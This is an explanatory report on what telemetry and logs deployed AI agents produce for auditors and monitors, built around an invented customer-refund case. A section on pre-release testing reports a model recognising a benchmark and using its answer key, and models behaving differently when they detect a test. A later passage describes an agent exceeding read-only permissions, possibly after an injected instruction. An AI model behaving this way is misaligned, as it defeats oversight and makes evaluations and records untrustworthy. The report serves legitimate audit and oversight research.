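# Interaction-time telemetry for deployed AI systems: what institutions, auditors and monitors receive

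## What is interaction-time telemetry, and who relies on it?

Interaction-time telemetry is the data that a running AI system automatically records about its operation and use: which prompt arrived, what the model produced, which other services the software called, who approved a step, and when. Engineers collect it primarily to find faults. It also serves as evidence when someone outside the engineering team needs to know what the system did on a particular day.

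Most of the vocabulary comes from ordinary software engineering. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, a guide from an open-source project for instrumenting software, describes telemetry as data that a system emits about its behaviour. The smallest unit is an event, a single occurrence recorded with its time. A log is a time-ordered collection of events. A log entry need not belong to a particular user's request, and OpenTelemetry warns that logs usually lack context, such as where in the program a call came from. Spans and traces supply that context. A span records one step, with a start, an end and named fields, and a trace links all the spans that served one request. For example, when a customer loads a page in a web shop, the request may pass through a gateway, a backend service and a database, and the trace would contain a span for each step.

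In an AI agent, the language model only produces output. The harness, the software around the model, gives it instructions, tools and memory and carries out its tool calls, which are requests to look something up or act in another system. A transcript is the full text of an interaction or agent run, including tool calls and, where the operator keeps it, the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the developer of the Claude models, uses "trace" as another name for a transcript. It is useful to distinguish the two terms because a trace can link every step of a request without containing any text that the customer or the model wrote.

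Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. A flight-booking agent's transcript may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

Providers and deployers hold most of these records. A provider develops and supplies a model or AI system, and a deployer uses an AI system in its own work or service. The European Commission's *Article 3* sets out the EU AI Act's legal definitions of both terms. Under these definitions, personal, non-professional use does not count as deployment, so a customer who chats with a shop's agent is not a deployer. A company that puts an AI system into service under its own name is the system's provider, even if the model inside comes from someone else, so one company can be both provider and deployer.

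### An invented refund

In this invented example, a retailer runs a customer-support agent on a provider's model, and the agent handles 1,000,000 interactions a month. A customer asks for a refund. The agent reads the order and the refund policy and proposes 180 euros. A supervisor clicks "approve" after four seconds. The agent then calls the payment service, which sends the money.

This exchange contains at least six events: the customer's message, the order lookup, the policy lookup, the proposal, the click and the payment call. The payment service keeps its own log, which records the 180 euro refund but not the conversation that led to it. A trace would link the payment to the click and the click to the proposal. To measure the four seconds, the retailer has to log both when the proposal appeared on the supervisor's screen and when the supervisor clicked. If it logs only the click, it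 can show that someone approved the refund but not how long that person looked at it.

Months later, several parties may ask about the refund, each with a different question:

- The retailer: did the agent apply the policy in force that day, and do supervisors catch wrong amounts?
- The provider: did the model misread the policy, or did the harness give it the wrong document?
- An auditor: how many of the month's refunds went out without a real review?
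- A regulator: did the retailer have working human oversight, and is this one fault or one of many?
- A court: who settled on 180 euros, and what did the agent tell the customer?
- The customer: why 180 euros and not the full price?

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) cites the 2024 case that held Air Canada responsible for false statements by its chatbot.

Whether anyone can answer depends first on coverage, the share of relevant interactions that have a usable record. If usable records survive for 950,000 of the month's one million interactions, coverage is 95 percent, and the auditor cannot tell from the records alone whether the missing 50,000 resemble the rest. The records also need integrity, meaning that nobody has altered them since the system made them. Answerability is separate from both and depends on the question. A record has it if it contains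 the information needed to answer that question. A complete, unaltered record of the click shows whether a supervisor approved the order, but not whether the supervisor read it. Four seconds seems too short for that, though the supervisor may have had the order on screen already.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) bases its principle of auditability on this kind of reconstruction. Under that principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. The guidance recommends that developers capture inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, and that deployers protect the logs. This is a demanding recommendation. If the agent had first considered refunding 120 euros, the retailer's records would have to show it.

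### Monitoring during operation and later audit

A monitor is a program or person that reads records during operation and raises alerts. An audit is a later examination of records against stated criteria. Suppose the retailer requires a supervisor's approval for any refund above 150 euros. A monitor can check for the approval as the agent prepares the payment call, and the retailer can have the harness hold the payment if the approval is missing. An auditor who receives the month's records is too late to stop the payments but can see patterns across refunds, such as one supervisor who approved hundreds in a row within seconds.

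Alamdari and colleagues make the same division between runtime monitoring and offline auditing of historical logs, and apply one method to both. A language model labels the events, and a program then checks the sequence of labels against a rule written in formal logic. Their examples include a ban on processing transactions above $10,000 without human authorisation. At any moment a rule can be satisfied, violated or still undecided. If a rule says that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice, an unpaid invoice never violates it, because the company could still pay it later. Neither a monitor nor an auditor can report a violation until someone adds a deadline to the rule.

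Official usage is looser. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes continuous monitoring as the ongoing, automated observation, analysis and control of systems in use, and audits as formal internal or external reviews of a model's performance and impacts or of an organisation's compliance. Under the AI Act, a "post-market monitoring system" covers everything a provider does to collect and review experience from use in order to correct faults, much of which is retrospective. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses a still broader definition, counting any type of measurement after deployment as monitoring. That report, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as NIST AI 800-4, lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing among its open questions.

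### Why tests before release cannot replace records of use

Providers and deployers test their systems before release, but records of use still matter, partly because outputs vary from run to run. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75 percent of attempts at a task succeeds three times in a row with probability 0.75³, or about 42 percent. Rare faults are harder to catch. If the retailer's agent pays a wrong amount once in 10,000 interactions, a test of 1,000 independent runs will show no wrong payments about 90 percent of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). At 1,000,000 interactions a month, the same fault produces about 100 wrong payments.

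Contexts also change after the test. Anthropic sketches a test for a refund agent in which the grading program requires an identity check, a refund of at most 100 and a confirmation message. The test's designer decided the correct answer in advance. In live use, the policy may have changed since the test, customers bring cases nobody foresaw, and there is no predefined correct answer for the 180-euro payment. Anyone judging that payment later needs to know which policy text the agent read.

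The third difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects the published cases. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that it was working on BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research, then found the answer key and used it. Recognition often leaves no sign in the transcript. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a technique that puts a model's internal states into words. Using it, the company found signs of test awareness on 26 percent of problems in a standard coding benchmark and in 16 percent of a test for destructive actions, against less than 1 percent of real conversations from users who had opted in to training. These figures don't show that the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. Better evidence of that comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo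 Research, an evaluation organisation. As Vishwarupe and colleagues recount it, covert behaviour increased when the experimenters suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation.

The problem affects some tests more than others. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute asked models to distinguish its staff's real use of a coding agent from test runs on standard tasks, and they did little better than chance. But when prompted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 could identify the institute's tests for research sabotage. Both models are older than the one in the BrowseComp case. Realistic tests of routine work may therefore predict behaviour in deployment better than tests of misconduct do, and misconduct is what a regulator would most want to rule out.

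Vishwarupe and colleagues put the gap into a formula. Let P_T be the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions and P_D its rate in conditions like ordinary use. The evaluation differential is

ED = P_T − P_D.

In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5 percent of test runs, and its developer claims a rate of at most 10 percent in deployment. If the differential is −0.20, the deployment rate is 0.05 + 0.20 = 25 percent, so the claim is false even though the test seemed to support it. More test runs do not help if the evaluator pools results from settings that look like tests and settings that don't. In an equal mix of the two, an agent that applies the refund policy correctly only when the setting looks like a test scores 50 percent, and so does an agent that gets it right half the time everywhere. One observed case proves that an agent can overpay customers, but a claim about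 how often it does so needs evidence from use.

Records of use also have weaknesses. Anthropic notes that production monitoring is reactive, because problems reach users before the company learns of them, and that the signals are noisy.

### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4 is the broadest survey of how practitioners see these problems. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 attendees from the NIST AI Consortium. These add up to 216 people, but Rao and colleagues give a total of over 250 participants and elsewhere thank about 200 external experts. They also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the report's anonymous quotations come from notes.

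NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of 9 March 2026, describes the report's main contribution as documenting challenges and reporting experts' views. The report groups monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. It does not measure how well monitoring works, and it gives no rate at which monitors catch faults and no estimate of how many deployers keep usable logs.

| Category | Guiding question | Examples of reported problems |
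|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Detecting declining performance; few datasets with known correct answers |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Fragmented logging |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Little research on feedback between people and AI; underused telemetry |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
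| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Little tracking of terms-of-service violations |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit; tracing the effects of openly released models |

The evidence for these entries is uneven. The entry on underused telemetry rests on a workshop remark that practitioners should think harder about what such data reveal about usage. Operational and compliance monitoring, where an outside investigator would first look for logs and evidence that rules were followed, made up a smaller share of both the workshop statements and the literature.

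Participants raised the lack of standards in all six categories. They said they had no trusted guidelines for methods and tools, were often unsure what to monitor, and did not know what to do when they found an anomaly. One asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring, given the number of compliance failures.

Poor information sharing makes this worse. Rao and colleagues cite research that found model developers do not know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors that use or passes the information on. Participants saw little incentive to report incidents, and much of the relevant information is proprietary. Even when a company is willing to share, personal data in activity logs and privacy promises to business customers can prevent it.

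Fragmented logging is the finding most relevant to the refund case. When parts of a system run on separate infrastructure, engineers struggle to collect and combine their logs. Communication delays also make it impossible to record the states of multiple agents at the same instant. The retailer's refund passed through an order system, a harness, the provider's model and a payment service, each of which may keep its own log.

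## What does the record of one interaction contain, and what is missing by default?

Engineers who want to combine logs from an order system, a harness and a payment service need all three to describe their steps in compatible terms. OpenTelemetry publishes such terms as semantic conventions, which are lists of field names with rules about when software should fill them in. One set covers generative AI, and its README lists spans, metrics and events for programs that call models, for particular providers' services, and for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools.

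A deployer that installs a ready-made library without changing its settings will hold whatever the library records by default. The conventions therefore strongly influence which records exist when an auditor or a customer asks questions months later.

### Spans for model calls, agents and tools

The basic unit is a span for one call to a model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives every field one of four requirement levels:

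- **Required:** the operation, such as "chat", and the provider's name.
- **Conditionally Required:** fields that apply in stated circumstances, such as an error type if the call ended in an error, or a conversation identifier if one is available.
- **Recommended:** among others, the name of the model that answered, the reason it stopped, and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) it read and produced.
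- **Opt-In:** the messages sent to the model, the messages it returned, the system instructions and the definitions of the tools it could use.

An operator has to switch on the Opt-In fields, so a default record contains almost none of the conversation. This is mainly for privacy, and the message fields carry a warning that they are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data. Tool definitions are off by default because they can be large. Even when the operator switches messages on, a library may offer ways to filter or shorten them, so an auditor who receives message text still needs to ask whether it is complete.

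The span has separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that responded, such as "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" in OpenTelemetry's examples. If a provider changes the version behind a general name, two refunds a few weeks apart can go to different models even though the retailer requested the same one. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the responding model's name but does not require it. If the library leaves it out, the retailer cannot tell from its own records which version handled the refund.

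The record can also name the wrong provider. Several platforms accept requests in OpenAI's format but run other companies' models, and a library that sees only the format may record OpenAI as the provider. According to OpenTelemetry, the model names and server address may help identify the real system.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating an agent and for invoking one. Each tool execution also gets its own span. An invocation span can hold the agent's identifier, name and version, and an identifier for a data source the agent used. The application supplies the version, which is useful only if the retailer updates it with every edit to the prompt or the harness.

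Each of these spans carries the identifier of its trace and, unless it is the first, the identifier of its parent, the span that led to it. A program can use these identifiers to rebuild the order and nesting of the steps. If the customer returns the next day to ask about the refund, that request starts a new trace, and only a conversation identifier would connect the two traces. OpenTelemetry asks libraries to record a conversation identifier when they have one readily available and otherwise leaves it to the application's developers.

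Some traces may never be stored, because operators can choose to keep only a sample. OpenTelemetry names five fields that libraries should fill in at the start of a span because sampling decisions may depend on them: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. All five are available before the model answers, so a sampling rule that runs at the start of the span can keep every call to a particular model, but it cannot identify which calls will lead to a refund. If the retailer keeps a random 10 percent of traces, it can expect to have the traces for about 10 of the month's 100 wrong payments, and it has a 10 percent chance of having the trace for any one disputed refund.

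### The conventions are still in development

In copies from April 2026, both OpenTelemetry span documents for these conventions have the status "Development", as do all their fields specific to generative AI. Only general fields, such as the error type and the server address, have the status "Stable". Business Tech Navigator reported in June that OpenTelemetry's working group had released a stable specification, but the project's own pages do not support that report.

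Those copies predate the conventions' move to a separate repository, which OpenTelemetry announces on the old page in a notice titled *Moved*. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article on the website of the software vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June and says that on 21 August the new repository still listed the status as Development and had no official release. Business Tech Navigator had attributed the stable release to that repository two months earlier. The better evidence indicates that the conventions were still in development in late August 2026.

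Changes to OpenTelemetry's conventions affect anyone who compares records over time. The database vendor Greptime (2026) lists changes for generative AI in every release from v1.37 to v1.41. For example, v1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and v1.41 added reasoning tokens. OpenTelemetry also tells libraries built for v1.36 or earlier to keep emitting the old version unless the operator chooses the new one. An auditor who searches a year of records for `gen_ai.provider.name` could therefore miss every call from a department with an older library, and might conclude that the department made no calls.

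### The refund as a trace

In the invented refund, suppose that the customer paid 240 euros and that the retailer's policy deducts 25 percent for opened packaging, which gives 180 euros. The retailer runs a library that follows v1.41 with its default settings and has added no fields of its own. Its trace might look like this, with times in seconds from the start of the request:

| Span | Start | Duration | Recorded fields |
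|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent refund-agent` | 0.00 | 8.10 | Agent version 3.2; conversation conv_81c4 |
| `chat model-x` | 0.05 | 1.20 | Requested model-x; response from model-x-2026-08-14; 1,850 tokens in, 48 out |
| `execute_tool get_order` | 1.27 | 0.15 | No error |
| `execute_tool get_policy` | 1.42 | 0.08 | No error |
| `chat model-x` | 1.55 | 1.90 | Same model names; 3,420 tokens in, 390 out, including 310 for reasoning |
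| `execute_tool issue_refund` | 7.60 | 0.45 | No error |

The first span is the parent of the other five. An engineer who wants to know why the request took eight seconds can see that most of the time passed between the second model call and the payment. The engineer can also see that nothing failed and that the agent looked up the policy before it paid.

The default record does not include the payment amount, 180 euros. The model supplied the amount as an argument when it requested the payment tool call, and the span for a model call holds such arguments in the output message, which is Opt-In. The payment service's log has the amount, but unless the harness passed on the trace identifier, an investigator has to match the log to the trace by time or order number.

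The default trace also omits the supervisor. The second model call ended at 3.45 seconds and the payment began at 7.60 seconds. In between, the proposal reached the supervisor's screen, the supervisor took four seconds to click, and the click travelled back. OpenTelemetry names operations for chat, retrieval and tool execution, among others, but none for human approval. The trace therefore contains only a 4.15-second gap, which a slow network or a queue could also have produced.

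| Missing from the default trace | How the retailer could record it |
|---|---|
| The customer's words and the agent's replies | Switch on input and output messages |
| The system prompt | Switch on system instructions |
| The amount the model proposed | Switch on output messages, which include tool arguments |
| The policy text the agent read | Switch on input messages, because the second model call includes the result of the lookup |
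| The policy's version | Have the policy service return a version number, or add a field |
| Who approved, and when | Add an event for the approval |
| What the supervisor saw | Save the contents of the approval screen |

The policy rows matter most for the provider's question of whether the model misread the policy or received the wrong document. Suppose the retailer had cut the deduction to 20 percent that morning, making the correct refund 192 euros. With the message text, an auditor can see whether the agent was given "25 percent" or "20 percent". The default trace shows that the policy lookup took 0.08 seconds and returned no error, which could happen whether the agent read an old document correctly or misread the new one.

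The last row matters most for the retailer's supervisors, because without a record of what the screen showed, an auditor cannot tell whether the supervisor saw a short summary of the price, the deduction and the result, or a long conversation and a policy document.

A record can contain all the text and still be hard to use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which Deshpande and colleagues gave models 148 agent traces in which experts had marked the faults. The best long-context model located the faults correctly in 11 percent of the traces. Newer models will probably do better, as the work expects, but its advice about format does not depend on that figure. In a plain chronological log, every reader has to work out where one attempt ended and the next began, and message timestamps do not resolve this. The work recommends that a record for human audit retain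 at least a run identifier, the identity of the task, and the versions of the model and its configuration.

### Raw reasoning, summaries and token counts

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. A retailer may hold the raw text, a summary, or neither.

Raw reasoning is the text the model generated while working out its answer. In the refund example, it might show that the model first considered a 50 percent deduction for worn goods, which would have given 120 euros, but rejected this because the customer had only opened the box. A summary is a separate text produced from the raw reasoning. It might read "checked the order against the refund policy and calculated the deduction", which would be accurate but omit the 120 euros. If the retailer has no reasoning text, it may still have a token count. The trace above records that the model used 310 tokens on reasoning, but not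 what they contained.

The retailer can therefore reliably follow the Singapore Consensus's recommendation to record rejected plans only if it holds the raw reasoning text, because a summary may omit a plan that the model wrote down and then abandoned. A deployer that calls a model over the internet can keep only the text that the provider chooses to return. An auditor who finds a field of reasoning text should ask the provider whether it is raw or summarised before drawing conclusions from what it omits.

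IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force's document system, proposes a standard for verifiable records of agent conversations. It argues that the people responsible for agents increasingly need to understand the agents' decisions afterwards, including their chain of thought, or written reasoning. In one of its examples, an agent with permission to read files instead calls tools that modify production systems. The tool calls alone would expose that breach, but reasoning text would help determine whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or followed a malicious instruction hidden in a file.

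Even raw reasoning is incomplete evidence of why a model acted. Anthropic's work on internal states, described earlier, found signs of test awareness that models often did not put into words. An auditor can see from the raw text what the model wrote before it proposed 180 euros, but the text may not include everything that caused the proposal.

### What the people did

The missing approval in the trace is part of a wider gap. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source tracing tool, to find faults and to meet the AI Act's logging requirement. It worked for finding faults, and the paper quotes the reaction, "Now we can trace exactly what happened." But it tracks use by customer organisation and does not identify the individual who oversaw a result. The paper says that fixing this would mean changing the login and logging systems and could conflict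 with data privacy. This is one company's experience, but it comes from a working installation, while several of the proposals below offer only examples.

Security guidance recommends logging more. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a standard from OWASP, a software security non-profit, under which audit logs of security-critical actions should record the approver's identity, the time, the parameters of the action and the outcome of the decision. For the refund, that would be a supervisor's staff number, the time of the click, "180 euros, order 5521" and "approved". The entry would not include the supervisor's reasons or the information the decision was based on.

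*Traccia* (2026) presents a governance platform that builds on OpenTelemetry traces and adds the reviewer's identity and decision, plus a comment if the reviewer writes one. In its example, the developers write no compliance code. People review traces the system has already produced, so the review is more like a later check than the supervisor's approval before payment.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) starts from a case very close to the refund, in which an agent proposes a customer credit above a policy threshold and asks for human review. Weeks later, an auditor needs to replay the case, including the agent's draft, the person's edit and the reason for it. The paper points out that systems may save only the final text after an edit, and that a log may show an approval without showing why the person gave it. It proposes storing each human change as a structured difference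 between the two versions, with a rationale. If the agent had proposed 240 euros and the supervisor had cut it to 180, this record would show the court that the supervisor settled on the amount, while a log with only the final figure would suggest that the agent had.

The record also omits what people do outside the exchange. *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) describes an AI assistant inside a computational notebook, a document that combines code with its results. In the AI logs, a user who never calls the assistant looks like a failure of adoption, whatever the real reason. The paper proposes a format that combines the situation that led to a request, the prompt, the response and the user's assessment in one object. The equivalent at the retailer is a supervisor who distrusts the agent and processes refunds by hand. The agent's traces would contain none of the supervisor's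 decisions, even though those decisions may be the best available evidence that the agent gets amounts wrong.

### The interaction-trace proposal

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, turns such complaints into a general claim. Current logs concentrate on system events such as inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that in high-risk work many serious failures come from elsewhere: people and systems are unclear about their roles, hand over tasks badly, fail to exercise oversight, or misunderstand each other and do not put it right. It calls the missing evidence the interaction-trace gap and proposes a minimum set of things to log. Applied to the refund, the entries might be:

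| Proposed field | Possible entry for the refund |
|---|---|
| Authority transitions | Above 150 euros, the power to pay passes from the agent to a supervisor |
| Declared and observed role | Declared: the agent proposes. Observed: supervisors accept nearly every proposal within seconds |
| Oversight checkpoints | The approval screen opened, showed the order and the amount, and closed after four seconds |
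| Repair episodes | The agent assumed the goods were worn; the customer corrected it |
| Grounding signals | The agent restated the condition of the goods and the customer confirmed it |
| Final decision ownership | The supervisor, by staff number |

Software can record some of these entries more directly than others. A harness can store the time a screen opened, but an agent's observed role is a judgement, which in the refund case rests on many approvals. If the retailer writes that judgement into its log, an auditor receives the retailer's opinion of its own oversight mixed in with the recorded events. The auditor would be better off with the approval times and screen contents for all refunds, and could then work out the agent's real role independently. Repair episodes raise a milder form of the same problem, because a person or another model has to decide that an exchange was a correction.

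The paper illustrates the schema with a synthetic hiring workflow. Hiring is a useful example because a system's ranking can easily determine a decision that is formally the recruiter's. A recruiter may officially choose whom to interview but open only the files that the system ranked highest. A log of inputs and outputs would contain the ranking and the final choice, but not which files the recruiter opened. Because the workflow is invented, it illustrates how to fill in the fields but provides no evidence of how often real recruiters behave this way.

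The second illustration is a real case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which concerned the airline's chatbot. The record that matters first in such a dispute is the text of what the chatbot told the customer, which falls under OpenTelemetry's Opt-In fields. The proposed schema would also record the source behind the answer, which would help explain why the chatbot got it wrong, and decision ownership, which would identify who at the airline was supposed to check such answers. But the airline lost the case two years before the schema existed, so the case is weak evidence that anyone needs these fields to establish responsibility.

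The paper's legal claim, that ordinary logs are insufficient for conformance with Article 12 of the AI Act, is also open to dispute. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reads the Act as prescribing minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. The practical argument against relying on ordinary logs is stronger. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) supports it, arguing that a log can meet the literal terms of a recording duty without showing whether a person could have intervened.

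### Traces serve debugging first

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) looked for the same gap in public documents about agents. It coded how clearly 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks, described certain functions of the harness. A checkpoint counted as clearly present only if the document placed a pause or review before a consequential action. An independent validator had to be separate from the component that acted, or use meaningfully different evidence. Contestability required a way for a person to challenge an action and obtain a review or remedy.

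| Function | Clearly present | Partial | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use through the harness | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Traces or other monitoring | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Placement of checkpoints | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| Independent validator | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| Undoing or repairing an action | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 34 |

The traces in these documents help developers reproduce failures and evaluators score tasks. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a trace can be complete for those purposes and still lack what an organisation needs to account for an action. The history of a tool call may show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient, which policy allowed the message, or who can retract it.

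They also work through a retail or airline service case, built from public benchmarks rather than incidents. Before a refund, the person approving it should see the exact order, the final amount and any restrictions, since "shall I proceed?" may not give them enough information. A separate check should compare the amount with the authoritative price and policy instead of relying on the agent's summary. At the retailer, that check would take the 240-euro price from the order system and the 25 percent deduction from the policy service, then recalculate the refund of 180 euros. Afterwards, the customer should receive an identifier for the action, the policy applied and the name of whoever reviews complaints.

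The counts need some caution. Documents entered the sample only if they exposed at least one mechanism through which the harness mediates action, so the high figure for tool use partly reflects the selection. Descriptions of traces outnumber those of checkpoints by 31 when only clear descriptions count, but by 14 (60 to 46) when partial ones are included. One person did the main coding, and the study reports no agreement rate with a second coder. Shi and DiFranzo checked the results by searching the texts for related terms, but the terms came from the same codebook, so the check is only partly independent. The mean hit rate was 0.49 for tools and traces, compared with 0.11 for checkpoints, remedies and similar controls.

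The pattern does hold among the 17 non-research sources, where nine clearly describe traces and one clearly describes a checkpoint. The study covers only public documents, so it cannot show how many retailers have excellent approval controls that they have never published. It suggests that an auditor who starts from public descriptions will learn a lot about what agents can do and little about how anyone stops or corrects them.

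### Cost, surveillance and the lack of trials

Cost is the easiest objection to quantify. The two model calls in the refund used 5,708 tokens, or about 23 kilobytes of text at roughly four bytes per token. A million similar interactions a month would take up about 23 gigabytes, which is a small amount of storage for a company of this size.

Long agent runs are more expensive, because the input field of each span contains the chat history sent with that call. If each of n calls adds k tokens to the history, the spans together store

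k × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. With 50 calls and 2,000 new tokens per call, that makes 2,550,000 tokens, although only 100,000 of them are distinct. A retailer could avoid most of this by storing each message once and referring to it from later spans. Too many small records have a cost of their own, however. Greptime attributes an earlier change in the conventions to per-message events that flooded long conversations and were painful to query.

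Demands on people's time are harder to manage. If 2 percent of the retailer's interactions need approval and supervisors spend 15 seconds writing each reason, the 20,000 reasons take about 83 hours a month. Supervisors might write only "ok" for many of them. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant approval leads to habituation, fatigue and superficial consent, so they would concentrate human attention before actions that are consequential or hard to reverse. The retailer might therefore ask for reasons only when a supervisor changes an amount or when a refund is well above the threshold.

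The more serious objection is worker surveillance, because the fields that show whether oversight took place also let an employer time every decision an overseer makes. Shi and DiFranzo cite Chappidi and colleagues (2025), who found that record-keeping for accountability can change how an organisation works, raise surveillance concerns and provoke resistance. Shi and DiFranzo propose limiting what the records may be used for, how long the organisation keeps them and who may see them. An auditor, a developer and a customer would each see a different view of the same underlying record. The company in *Engaged AI Governance* faced the same conflict when it considered logging individual overseers.

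Monitoring how long supervisors spend on each review can also make those times misleading. A supervisor who knows that four seconds looks careless can leave the screen open for thirty without reading any more than before. A sounder test is to insert a few refunds with known errors into the queue and count how many the supervisors catch, which does not require timing individual clicks.

No field trial yet shows that the interaction-trace schema improves audits. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* supports the schema with an invented workflow, one past dispute and a comparison with other proposals. A useful trial would give one group of auditors ordinary traces with message text and another group the same traces plus the proposed fields. It would then compare how many planted faults each group found and how long each took. Shi and DiFranzo call for related experiments that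 vary the timing and content of checkpoints and measure error detection, comprehension and fatigue.

Until someone runs such trials, the retailer has the best reasons to start by logging the message text, the policy version and the contents of the approval screen. Software can record all three without a supervisor writing anything, and with each one an auditor could answer a question about the 180 euros that can't be answered from the default trace. The retailer has less reason to log observed roles and repair episodes, because an auditor can often derive them later from the same material.

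## Where is the record made, and what can each party not see?

The message text travels between the harness and the model provider, the policy version comes from the retailer's policy service, and the approval screen exists only on a supervisor's computer. A company's logs can contain only what is available at the capture points it uses, which are the places in the system where software records events. Anyone who wants a log has to ask the owner of the capture point that recorded it.

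### Six capture points on the path of one refund

Software on the phone where the customer writes the message could record what appeared on the screen and what the customer did with the answer, but the phone belongs to the customer, and the retailer receives only what its website or app sends back. The retailer has more control over a supervisor's work computer. A record from that computer might show that the supervisor had the order open in another window for a minute before approving the refund, which would change how an auditor reads the four-second approval.

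The deployer's application is the software behind the customer's chat page and the supervisor's approval screen. It can log the customer's account, the supervisor's login, the text it displayed and the time of the click. It has no record of the steps between sending a request to the agent and getting a reply. If the retailer bought the application from a supplier, the supplier decides which events the retailer can export.

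Many companies send their requests to outside models through a network gateway, a server that forwards requests and can log or block them. A gateway can record every department's requests to every provider in one format. It can log the text only if applications address their requests to the gateway, because equipment that only forwards encrypted traffic records little more than a destination, a time and a size. The gateway has no record of requests that take another route. When the provider runs a tool, such as web search, on its own servers, no separate call for that tool passes through the gateway.

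The harness usually produces the most complete record, because it assembles each prompt, carries out each tool call and receives each result. But it records what a tool returned, which can differ from what the tool did. If the payment service sends the money and the connection then drops, the harness may log an error even though the customer has the 180 euros. The same team often writes both the code that carries out actions and the code that logs them, so one mistake can affect both.

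The provider's servers receive every model call the retailer sends them. The provider can log which model version answered and may hold raw reasoning that it does not return to customers. It also receives the policy text, because the harness includes it in the second model call. In the refund trace, no model call follows the payment, so the provider's record ends with the model's request to pay 180 euros. The provider cannot tell whether a supervisor agreed or the money went out.

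One company may develop a model and another may host it. For example, a retailer can use an Anthropic model through Vertex AI, Google's platform for hosting models, where Google has its own logging rules. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Google logs prompts and responses for 60 days for certain designated models, including Claude Mythos, regardless of the developer's retention practices. An auditor who asks only the developer could therefore miss text that the host holds.

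The last capture point is the tool's server. The payment service has the best evidence of the outcome, because it records whether 180 euros left the account. It has no record of the conversation, and it identifies the caller by the credentials sent with the request. If the agent and the supervisors use the same credentials, the payment service cannot distinguish the agent's refunds from those a supervisor entered by hand.

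| Capture point | What it can record | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's device | What appeared on screen; what the person did before and after | Model calls and tool calls | The customer, or the employer on work devices |
| Deployer's application | Accounts, displayed text, approval clicks | Steps inside the agent | The deployer or its software supplier |
| Network gateway | Requests and responses that pass through it | Other routes; tools on the provider's servers; later use of the output | The deployer's network or security team |
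| Harness | Prompts, tool arguments, tool results, the order of steps | What a tool really did; reasoning the provider withholds | The deployer or the agent's supplier |
| Provider's servers | Model calls, model version, token counts, raw reasoning | Approvals, final outcomes, calls to other providers | The model's provider, the hosting platform, or both |
| Tool or third-party server | The action and its result | The conversation and the reasons for the action | The deployer or another company |

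No row in the table covers the whole refund. An auditor needs at least the payment service's log and a record containing the text, from the harness, gateway or provider, to connect the customer's words to the money. The auditor also needs the application's record of the approval to judge the supervisor's review.

### What four large vendors offer

Ansari's paper classifies twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the point of use by how close each is to practical deployment. Six of these concern monitoring. Ansari examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Vertex AI in detail and that of Amazon's Bedrock platform more lightly, using copies saved in May 2026. The results therefore show what vendors say they offer, and Ansari did not test whether the logs were complete.

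| Monitoring mechanism | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Vertex AI | AWS Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1: Token counts for each request | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| M2: Which specialised parts of the model ran | No | No | No | No |
| M3: Separate counts for cached and reasoning tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| M4: Which region served the request | Partial | No native offering | Partial | Partial |
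| M5: Account identity and request tracing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| M6: Energy used by each request | No | No | No | No |

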